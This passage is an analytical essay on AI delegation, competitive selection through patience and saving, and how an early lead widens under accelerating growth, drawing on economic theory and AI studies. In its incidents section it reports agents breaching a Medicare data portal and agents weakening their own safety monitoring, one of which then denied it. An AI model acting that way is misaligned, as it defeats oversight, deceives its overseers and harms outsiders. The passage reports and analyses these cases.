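Much of the evidence since then supports the economic half, as customers now pay companies for agents. The evidence for the claim about intelligence is more mixed, because language models acquired much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, and developers then built agents on top of those models. But Anna can use an agent and supervise it somewhat, as most users do, rather than choose between an adviser and an unsupervised agent.

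### How much people delegate, and what they get for it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI, Claude, including some from Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks permission for each action. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among people who had used it around 750 times. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had largely stopped approving each step beforehand and instead watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong, which let them supervise without making the AI wait. Some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people getting round to changing the default setting.

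Most of this delegation was modest. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, anyone willing to delegate more could have gained an advantage. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with Anthropic's inference, but the models also improved over those months, so it doesn't show that intervening less caused the success. In later data that Anthropic collected up to April 2026, Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week.

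*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether someone can hand over a whole job. It uses 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analyses, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model of that name scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

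That is a very large rise in thirteen months, but a client who never checks the work would still get an unacceptable result more often than not. Suppose, with the speeds from the earlier example, that a good decision earns $1 and that Anna's review catches every bad one. If 1% of decisions are bad, Bruno earns more from his hundred unreviewed decisions an hour than Anna does from her nine reviewed ones, unless each mistake costs more than about $90. If 59% are bad, as on the index, Anna earns more if each mistake costs over 64 cents. So the advantage of not asking depends heavily on the AI's reliability, which is improving quickly.

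Software rewrites show how much one supervisor can already do when mistakes are easy to catch. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), whose company Anthropic had bought, described using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was larger, at more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work over three and a half months, and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At OpenAI, three engineers directing agents produced about a million lines from scratch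 in five months.

Sumner's project involved a lot of review, but humans did very little of it. Two other copies of Claude checked every line with instructions to assume it was wrong, and an existing test suite made over a million checks on the finished program. Sumner spent about three hours on preparatory discussion, then watched the process and changed the instructions when something failed. For instance, two minutes into the first full run, the agents began undoing one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused this. The team fixed all 19 known regressions in the new version, meaning things that had worked before and now didn't.

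Bruno can't test a decision to buy a port or enter an alliance the way programmers can test translated code. He will see one outcome, years later, and even then he may not know whether he was wrong or unlucky. Success in translating code is therefore good evidence that people can delegate execution, but much weaker evidence that they can delegate strategy.

Across the economy, the returns are hard to see. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". These findings are evidence against the idea that adopting AI already transforms the average firm. They are less informative about delegation, since a company can use AI every day and still have people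 approve everything. Averages can also hide a few firms that are pulling ahead, and a few are enough for selection to work. In the two-firm market above, both owners had to delegate and both made less money. Flat profits would therefore be expected if AI were doing little, but they might also occur if competition were passing the gains on to customers. Productivity figures are better evidence, because they should still include gains that went to customers.

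### Mistakes, incidents and nobody's job

Unsupervised agents have also done things their owners regretted. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. In one incident, in June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The rate of misbehaviour is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

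If every AI were perfectly intent-aligned, none would deliberately disobey or deceive its principal, but honest mistakes would remain. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, after which one of them falsely denied it. An AI that was trying to do what OpenAI wanted would not have lied, but it might still have misread the instruction. An agent that works without asking has more time to build on such a mistake.

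Intent alignment also leaves the risk of harm to outsiders. An aligned agent that understood OpenAI's wishes would presumably have stayed out of the Medicare portal, but an equally aligned agent would have gone in if its principal wanted the data or didn't care how the job got done. The principal suffers for this only if the victims can find out who was responsible and penalize them. If they can't, a willingness to let agents act freely on other people's property is an advantage.

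Dividing work among a large team of agents can also make the result worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. A single agent had to choose where to compromise. In the team version, a manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and by only about 1 and 5 points with two weaker models. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's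 capability doesn't predict how well a team will behave.

The main reason for the gap on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own piece, so the team was less likely to test the whole system, notice that it was missing patients, or do anything about it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most effective measure was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one of the eight programmers in charge of meeting them.

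Perfect intent alignment wouldn't automatically remove this problem, because principals often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and agents that rewrote their colleagues' work whenever they saw fit would cause other trouble. But Anna or Bruno could fix it by telling the manager agent to appoint somebody, and then carry on delegating without Anna having to read anything. The evidence is also limited, since Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks with deliberately conflicting goals.

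Being less safe also doesn't necessarily make an actor less competitive. On the sepsis task, a program that caught fewer cases generally also saved more money, so patients would have borne most of the harm from the team's neglect. A principal who cared about patients would have lost something important without anyone deciding it, while one who cared about growth might not have minded.

### Keeping only the choices that matter

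An actor who wants time to think can combine Anna's habits with Bruno's. She can delegate all execution but keep for herself the choices that nobody can undo and the decision about which ultimate goals to pursue. If she loses almost nothing by doing this, broad delegation gives Bruno very little lasting advantage over careful people.

The evidence on present-day agents is encouraging. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the nearly one million agent actions in its sample looked irreversible, and gave the ordinary example of emailing a customer. If Anna reviewed only those actions, she would make 93 decisions an hour to Bruno's 100. With an AI ten times faster, she would make about 556 to his 1,000, but by then she could surely stop reviewing the emails. Sumner says he faced only two big questions, whether to translate everything at once and how closely to follow the original, and describes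 the rest as tactics. He adds that the choice of programming language used to be a one-way decision for a project like his. When AI makes work easy to redo, fewer choices need careful thought.

Actors who reserve irreversible choices for themselves are at a disadvantage when those choices must be made quickly. If the only deep harbour on the coast comes up for sale and Bruno's AI can bid within a second, Anna loses it by taking six minutes to decide, however rarely she steps in. She can prepare by giving her AI a standing instruction, such as permission to buy any harbour below a certain price. She might spend an afternoon writing a rule that covers a thousand later purchases. But the rule only covers situations she anticipated, and giving the AI more discretion to handle others means delegating more of her strategy.

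She might also fail to notice an irreversible choice because it arrives as many small reversible ones. Her company could become dependent on one supplier through a series of contracts, none of which would have that effect alone. Anthropic's 0.8% figure doesn't show how common this is, because the company judged each action in isolation and couldn't see their combined effect. An intent-aligned AI would try to warn her, but it would have to do so often enough to preserve the control she meant to keep without recreating the bottleneck. Claude Code already asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

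Some choices will be too hard for Anna to judge. Wei Dai's chess player could not improve on her program's moves, and a person who vetoes a plan she doesn't understand will probably do harm as often as good. Keeping such decisions for herself would delay them and gain Anna little. This doesn't apply to her final goals, because an AI could be very good at acquiring harbours and still not know whether she would prefer clinics or forests.

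In markets like the two-firm example, an actor who keeps a veto over her AI's tactics loses money even if she never uses it, because her rival knows she might give way and produces more. But she can commit her AI to an aggressive level of output and still wait fifty years to decide what to do with the profits. She loses little by keeping her final goal open as long as her wealth can still be put to different uses. She loses more if the best opportunities go to people who commit themselves early, for example because partners want to know what they are joining.

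As with Anna's spending, the long-run effect depends on whether the loss recurs. Missing one harbour does her little harm unless she is late for every other one too, or owning the first makes it easier to get the next. A rule that slowed everyone down equally, as proposals to pace AI development aim to do, would give her time to think without falling behind. Without such a rule, the people most at risk are those who must often make urgent, irreversible decisions, as in a war or a scramble for unclaimed territory.

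## Saving and patience in compounding growth

Anna's spending on clinics slows her growth every year, while her approvals slow it only where decisions are frequent or urgent. In standard economic models of saving, if two owners earn the same return, the one who cares more about the future usually spends less, reinvests more, and gains share. This is nearly the opposite of how people often picture competition, with those who grab what they can today pushing aside those who think about the distant future.

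### How impatience affects growth

Suppose Anna and Clara both earn a return $r$ on their capital, and Clara now builds a few clinics each year instead of saving them all for later. Let $\rho$ be an owner's impatience. If $\rho$ is 3%, a benefit counts for about 3% less with each year she has to wait for it. Let $\theta$ be her aversion to uneven consumption, where consumption is whatever she spends instead of reinvesting. If her consumption rises by 1%, the value to her of one more dollar of consumption falls by $\theta$%.

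Once she has found her best plan, she gains nothing by moving a dollar of spending from this year to next. The saved dollar earns $r$. It loses $\rho$ because she has to wait, and a further $\theta g$ because her spending will have grown by $g$ and she will need the dollar less. These balance when $r = \rho + \theta g$, so

$$g = \frac{r - \rho}{\theta}.$$

If the return is constant, she spends a constant fraction of her wealth, so her wealth also grows at $g$. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, derives the same rule for investors who face risk, using a return adjusted for that risk.

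Suppose the return is 5% and $\theta$ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility. If Clara's impatience is 1%, she spends 1% of her wealth each year and the rest grows her wealth at 4%. If Anna's is 3%, she spends 3% and her wealth grows at 2%. The ratio of Clara's wealth to Anna's doubles about every 35 years. If they start equally rich, Anna spends three times as much at first, but Clara is spending more after 55 years. If Clara starts with only 1% of their combined wealth, she needs about 230 years to match Anna's wealth.

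When both have the same $\theta$, the gap in their growth rates is the gap in their impatience divided by $\theta$, whatever the return is. But a patient owner can lose if she is also more averse to uneven consumption. If Clara's $\theta$ is 2 and Anna's is still 1, they both grow at 2% when the return is 5%, but at a 7% return Clara grows at 3% and Anna at 4%. Clara expects to be rich later, so she sees less reason to save. High returns therefore favour people for whom extra resources never lose much of their value, such as a power maximiser or an altruist who values the thousandth clinic as much as the first.

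### The thrifty and the improvident

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) considers families that live forever and differ in their impatience. The return on capital falls as a society accumulates more of it. Families whose impatience is below the return keep saving and spend more over time, while those whose impatience is above it run their capital down. Ramsey concluded that society would end up with two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Bliss here means the highest well-being a family could conceivably have, which Ramsey assumed a finite income could buy.

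Economists call this Ramsey's conjecture, and Robert Becker proved a version of it in 1980. In Becker's model, households earn wages, can't borrow against future wages, and always want to consume more. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on their wages. The return on capital has fallen to the most patient household's rate of impatience.

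If Clara is that household, the return ends up at 1%. By the growth rule, her wealth then stays constant while Anna's shrinks by 2% a year. Anna does much worse than at a constant 5% return, where she loses share but keeps getting richer. More generally, according to the economist Hayashi, at a constant interest rate some households grow rich without limit and others dwindle, but when returns diminish, all except the most patient dwindle. Becker's impatient households still have their wages, but they would lose those too if AI did nearly all the work and human labour earned almost nothing.

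The sorting can take a very long time. Ramsey noted that saving may take centuries to bring an economy to equilibrium. The sorting also depends on families caring about their descendants. Ramsey considered another case, in which people start adult life with nothing and spend all their savings before they die. The patient still save more, but their advantage starts again from zero in each generation. An AI that manages a fortune for centuries under fixed instructions would bring the world closer to Ramsey's case of immortal families.

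Newcomers can also change the result. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds people who arrive with no capital and whom existing households don't plan for. In some of the resulting equilibria, less patient households keep part of the capital, and public debt or certain taxes and subsidies can cause this.

Some indirect evidence suggests that selection for patience has already happened. Stefanski and Trew (2019) point out that people differ greatly in patience, that children tend to inherit their parents' preferences, and that patient people have more children. They offer this as one explanation of why interest rates have fallen over millennia. But interest rates also depend on how safe lenders feel and how much capital there is, so the fall is weak evidence for any one cause.

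### Patience and accurate beliefs

Clara could save more than Anna and still lose if she invests badly. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey, describes a 1992 result about which investment rule wins. The winning rule is to save at the highest rate and divide the savings between possible outcomes according to their true probabilities. An investor who follows this rule by habit, without maximising anything, can drive out rational investors whose preferences lead them to another rule.

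Suppose that each year Anna and Clara divide their savings between claims that pay if a fair coin lands heads and claims that pay if it lands tails. Anna correctly puts half on each. Clara thinks heads has a 60% chance, so she puts 60% on heads. They face the same prices, which therefore cancel out when we compare them. After one head and one tail, and leaving aside how much each of them saves, Anna's wealth relative to Clara's has changed by a factor of

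$$\frac{0.5}{0.6}\times\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 1.042.$$

That is about 2% a year in Anna's favour, which almost exactly cancels Clara's two-point advantage in patience.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a general result for *complete markets*, in which people can bet on or insure against every possible event. For repeated independent events like the coin, each trader has a survival index

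$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q_i(x)}.$$

The discount factor $\beta_i$ is the weight trader $i$ gives to next year relative to this year, so $\ln\beta_i$ is the negative of the trader's rate of impatience. The sum measures how far the trader's probabilities $q_i$ are from the true ones $p$, and is zero if they are right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. In the coin example, Anna's index is −0.0300 and Clara's is −0.0304.

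An owner loses some growth to impatience each year, but she loses some to wrong beliefs with every bet. If Anna and Clara bet on ten coins a year, Clara's mistake lowers her growth by about 20 percentage points a year relative to Anna's, and her patience can't make up for it. Equally capable AI advisers should narrow such differences, provided that their principals act on the forecasts. A principal who keeps overruling a good forecaster because she feels sure about heads has the same problem as Clara.

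Aversion to uneven consumption doesn't appear in the index because the theorem assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. Under that assumption, the survivor can't keep growing, the return settles near her rate of impatience, and only those at least as patient as she is can avoid shrinking. Blume and Easley's survey shows that this aversion matters again in an economy that keeps growing, as it did when Anna outgrew a more patient Clara at a 7% return.

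The theorem can also fail in incomplete markets. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors with the same discount factor buy the only available asset. The realist knows that it doubles their money each period, while the optimist believes that it triples it. The optimist saves more because they expect a higher return. The realist would bet against this forecast, but there is no market for that bet. The optimist's wealth relative to the realist's grows by half each period, so if they start with equal wealth, the realist has about 2.5% of the total after nine periods. Coury and Sciubba found more generally that in incomplete markets some wrong beliefs survive whatever the traders' discount factors are.

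Markets would be complete only if people could bet on things like who will control a new technology in eighty years, and be certain that the winner would be paid. The cases where the theorem fails may therefore matter more than the theorem itself for the contests that shape the long-run future. These cases don't favour impatience, though, since Blume and Easley's optimist wins by saving more.

### Betting too much and too little

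Growth also depends on how much an owner risks. If she is offered an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time, her average gain is largest when she stakes everything. But if she keeps staking everything, she will be left with nothing the first time she loses.

The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the stake that maximises long-run growth. Because gains and losses multiply rather than add, it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet, the stake should be a fraction of wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20% here. The table shows the results for someone who wins exactly 60 of 100 such bets.

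| Fraction staked each time | Average gain per bet | Final wealth ÷ starting wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | 0.78 |
| 60% | 12% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

Doubling the Kelly stake doubles the average gain per bet but turns steady growth into a slow loss. A power maximiser that wanted the largest possible *average* fortune would therefore stake everything each time and almost certainly end up with nothing. An altruist who valued every extra clinic equally and cared only about the average number built would do the same.

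Reckless investors could perhaps do well as a group because a few lucky ones become enormously rich, and the economist J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued along these lines in 1991. Blume and Easley reply that with any fixed number of investors, the group's share of wealth eventually goes to zero. If a million people stake everything on separate bets of this kind, about 37 are left after 20 rounds, each with a million times what they started with, and the group has 38 times its original wealth. After 40 rounds, almost certainly nobody is left. Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but the reckless group would win a contest that ended after 20 rounds.

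Staking too little also slows growth, which is part of the reason investors with wrong beliefs can win even in complete markets. A risk-averse investor will stake less than the Kelly rule recommends even if all her beliefs are accurate. An equally risk-averse optimist will stake more than she does, which may be closer to the amount that maximises growth.

In the usual models, another effect cancels this advantage. These models use one number for both the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven consumption. When that number is high, the optimist earns more by taking risks but also expects to be rich, and so spends more now. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) uses preferences that let the two differ, so people can be very wary of gambles without much minding if their spending rises over time. For a wide range of plausible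 values, the less accurate investor dominates or both survive. QuantEcon shows that both can survive only if people dislike risk more than uneven consumption. If they dislike uneven consumption more, chance may determine which investor takes over.

Borovička's investors never learn from their mistakes, but capable AI advisers would presumably correct them. Even so, better advice wouldn't remove the disadvantage of caution. If Anna's AI told her that a larger stake would maximise her long-run growth, she could believe it and still refuse because she doesn't want the risk. Someone who wanted growth more than safety would then gain on her without holding any false beliefs.

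### From patience to altruism

In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) is hopeful about the values that will gain power if selection favours patience. He begins by denying that evolution favours selfishness as such. He argues, as he does again in his 2019 essay on strategy-stealing, that altruists have as much reason as egoists to gather resources first and spend them later.

Christiano admits that history doesn't look like this, and he gives two reasons. The first is that animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution gave them drives that make them multiply and compete. Organisations have a similar difficulty. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while others find it hard to expand merely as a means without compromising their values. The second reason is that values drift. A foundation that wants to grow has to hire people, and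 they gradually pull its values back towards those of the population it hires from. Machines that could plan well and keep their goals would remove both obstacles.

Selection would then favour whoever cared most about later outcomes. Patient investors would accumulate wealth, people who cared about the future might have more children, and people who wanted to influence government a century from now would use their political power for that rather than to win today. Christiano called this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

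Patience could serve any goal, but Christiano thinks that most selfish preferences concern the near term and will lose influence. He says that when people consider the distant future, they tend to reason in a more public-spirited way, to want their values to improve with reflection, and to care about fairness. He guessed that, judged by his own values, a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own preferences, but probably not a thousand times worse. He based this mainly on academics and intellectuals, who he acknowledged may not be typical.

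This is the weakest step, because people give nothing up by stating hopes for the distant future, and those who do give up present consumption for it may be unusual. They need not be philanthropists, since a dynasty that wants its name to last a thousand years is just as patient.

### Fanatics and hesitant altruists

Crawford (2024) divides the argument into three premises in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce future suffering. The premises are that people who care about the long term will gain disproportionate influence, that their values will be close to Christiano's, and that if both are true, the future will be good. Crawford disputes all three.

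He first uses the replicator equation to show how the argument could succeed. If patient altruists make up 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, they reach 10% within five years and 60% within ten. He then adds *fanatics*, such as Nazis, Maoists or religious extremists, who also care strongly about the future but want something very different. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls once the population's average rate of spread exceeds theirs.

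Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. In another of his examples, fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and fall to 0.8 the rest of the time, while the altruists stay at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, yet the altruists come to outnumber each of them. With ten such groups, each averages only 0.92. So a movement that grows in crises and then collapses can lose to one that grows steadily.

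Saving alone could hardly give fanatics the lead that Crawford imagines. With a 5% return, an altruist who spends 1% of her wealth each year grows it at 4%, and a fanatic who spends nothing grows his at 5%. To grow much faster than that, fanatics would have to win converts, take other people's property or find better investments. Crawford thinks they recruit well when people are frightened and are readier to seize power, so the worry about them is mostly about persuasion and force. But he also suggests that altruists may reason better and be easier to cooperate with.

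Crawford objects to the first premise, arguing that altruists who care about the long term may hesitate because they know how much is at stake, how little anyone can foresee, and that they might later change their minds about what is good. Someone with short-term aims may act without these doubts and change the future by accident. His example is Donald Trump, whom he regards as short-termist. Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects. But while these doubts are reasons to avoid drastic or irreversible steps, they are not reasons to avoid saving.

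Crawford's case against the third premise depends partly on the possibility that altruists fail to align their AI, which can't happen if all AI is intent-aligned. He also says altruists might give their AI values they would reject after more thought, and intent alignment doesn't prevent that.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai questioned whether planners with stable values could compete. He suggested that the ones people manage to build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other kinds of minds and organisations, even if they could last without rivals. Many AI researchers preferred to build systems from a mixture of heuristics, without an explicit long-term plan. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. He thought the chance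 of people handling the transition well was above 50% but below 90%.

Assuming that every AI is intent-aligned partly answers Wei Dai's objection, since even an AI built from heuristics would then be trying to serve its principal's long-term aims. But if Clara had to check her AI constantly to keep it faithful to a subtle goal, the checking would slow her growth, and a rival with a cruder goal would avoid that slowdown.

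### Saving patiently and acting late

The growth rule gives a rough idea of how much a patient owner can hesitate before she loses her advantage. With a 5% return and logarithmic utility, Clara gains 2% a year on Anna. If she loses a fifth of her wealth by thinking too long about an investment, she regains her position relative to Anna in 11 years. But if hesitation cuts her return from 5% to 3% every year, her wealth grows at 2%, the same as Anna's, and her patience gives her no advantage. Against someone as patient as she is, she would never make up even the single loss.

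A power maximiser is the most patient saver, because it wants to spend only on further growth. At a 5% return its wealth grows at 5%, and the ratio of its wealth to Clara's doubles about every 69 years. If returns fall as capital accumulates, Clara begins to run down her fortune once the return drops below 1%, but the power maximiser keeps saving. It also has no equivalent of bliss, the point at which Ramsey's thrifty families stop saving.

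Clara can match it by also spending nothing, as she originally planned. She then has to decide when to start building clinics. If shares of wealth eventually stop changing, perhaps because everything worth owning has an owner and the law protects ownership, she can wait until then to spend freely. If they never stop changing, she falls behind once she starts spending.

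## Accelerating growth and the value of an early lead

Clara could match the power maximiser by saving as much as it did, because in those models an owner's growth depends on her choices and on a rate of return that is the same for everyone. If being larger made owners grow faster, an owner who started behind would fall further behind even if she copied her rival's choices.

### How a lead widens by itself

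Suppose two countries are identical except that one has twice the output of the other. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the first stays twice as large. This holds whether the rate is 4% or 400% a year, so fast growth alone doesn't increase the leader's relative advantage.

Now suppose that each country's growth *rate* is proportional to its output $Y$. Output then increases in proportion to its own square:

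$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}.$$

With $k = 0.1$, the larger country starts out growing at 20% per period and the smaller one at 10%, and both speed up.

| Periods | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output at period 5. This is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then, when the country reaches some limit of technology or resources.

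The ratio of the leader's output to the other country's, minus one, rises in proportion to the leader's own output. When the larger country grew fivefold, from 2 to 10, the ratio minus one also grew fivefold, from 1 to 5. A country with a small lead therefore has to grow enormously before it dominates. A country that starts with 70% of the two countries' combined output has to grow about 74-fold to reach 99% of it, but one that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold.

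Measured in time, the lead stays constant. The smaller country takes five periods to reach an output of 2, and then repeats the larger country's history five periods late. If the larger country pauses for one period, its lead shrinks to four. The next table shows the effect on their sizes after four periods.

| Who pauses for one period | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
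| Nobody | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Larger country | 5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Smaller country | 10 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Both | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The same pause reduces the larger country's output by half and the smaller one's by a seventh, because the larger one would have been growing faster. But the larger country would still be ahead, since it could stop for nearly five periods before the smaller one caught up.

When growth is faster than exponential, an actor without an early lead can fall far behind by pausing. Suppose Bruno and Clara both start at 2, and Clara stops investing for one period to think about what she values. After four periods he has 10 and she has 5. After 4.9 periods he has 100 and she has 9. If both had grown exponentially at 20% per period, the same pause would have left him 22% ahead, and that percentage would have stayed constant. Clara avoids this loss if her AI keeps investing while she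 thinks.

### Why growth might speed up

A rich country today can build factories quickly, but it can't produce people to work in them. With AI and robots, it could use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output and then more labour again. Some of that labour could also do research that would make the rest more productive.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the research part of this loop. AI systems add to the workforce that develops AI, which then builds better systems that add to it further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies have feedback loops, and reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time, as output does in the equation above. It also models an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more computing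 capacity and data. This second loop lets an actor with more money grow faster.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says some version of the research loop already exists, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of computing. It criticises a simpler model for implying, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If the paper is right, running more copies of a mediocre AI won't keep growth accelerating unless the AI also becomes able to do new tasks.

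Whether the loop accelerates or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh these diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) puts more weight on bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit the whole process, as Anna's reviews do. He argues that the speedup in research depends on these bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and its productivity at them. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result, provided AI takes over tasks fast enough.

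Growth in the physical economy might accelerate next. *The industrial explosion* argues that human workers following AI instructions could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then build copies of themselves about once a year. A guest on Forethought's podcast reached a similar doubling time by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free.

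If two economies start doubling every year at the same time, both grow exponentially and the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The runaway lead in the first table requires the doubling time to keep shrinking as the economy grows, for example because a larger economy develops better robots. But even with a constant doubling time, a country that starts a year late will be half as large, relative to its rivals, as it would otherwise have been, for as long as the doubling continues.

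### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He uses the same equation, assumes that AI has automated both mental and physical work, and leaves military intervention aside. He calls his conclusions tentative.

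The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If larger economies grow faster and other countries trade freely with one another, those countries form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else combined. Davidson thinks an AI lead could give a country that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A quarter share cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

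Assadi uses the same precedent but puts Britain's rise at about 1% to 15% of world output, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would require the country's economy to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world, whereas Britain's grew about 17-fold. A 17-fold increase would take a country from 15% to about 75%, which is still well above Davidson's threshold.

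Assadi also says the result would be much the same if the leader kept growing at ordinary modern rates while its rivals stagnated for a long time. But several countries might accelerate at almost the same time, whether moderately or explosively, and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

No country could cut itself off from trade without significant economic losses. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps in different parts of the world, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch machine maker ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces every country's output to a third. A country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. That country could threaten a break to get favourable terms, or withdraw gradually. If economies were doubling within weeks, a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting for dominance.

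That conclusion depends heavily on the losses being equal. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and a break in trade divides its output by five but divides the other countries' output by only two, because they can still trade among themselves. The leader's share falls to 37.5%, and the others outgrow it.

Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that technology spreads. Others can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, an American AI might teach a German company to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany.

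Under the equation, if the countries with outputs of 2 and 1 share everything they learn, each one's growth rate depends on their combined output. Both then grow at the same accelerating rate, and after three periods they have outputs of 20 and 10. If they share nothing, they have 5 and 1.4. Refusing to share raises the leader's output from 2 times the other country's to 3.5 times, but leaves the leader with a quarter of the output it could have had.

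A leader who wanted wealth would share. Only one who cared about relative position would accept the loss from not sharing, so here a desire for dominance changes what an actor does, instead of being one of many motives for the same investments. A power maximiser will want the larger share if it expects a later scramble for resources in which size decides the outcome, and the larger output otherwise.

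Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that today's United States would make that effort against other democracies. A small group that had seized power with obedient AI might, and so might an American-led bloc trying to leave authoritarian states behind. The bloc could build on existing export controls on chips. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage in rapid industrial growth, and so could win the industrial race even after losing the race to general AI.

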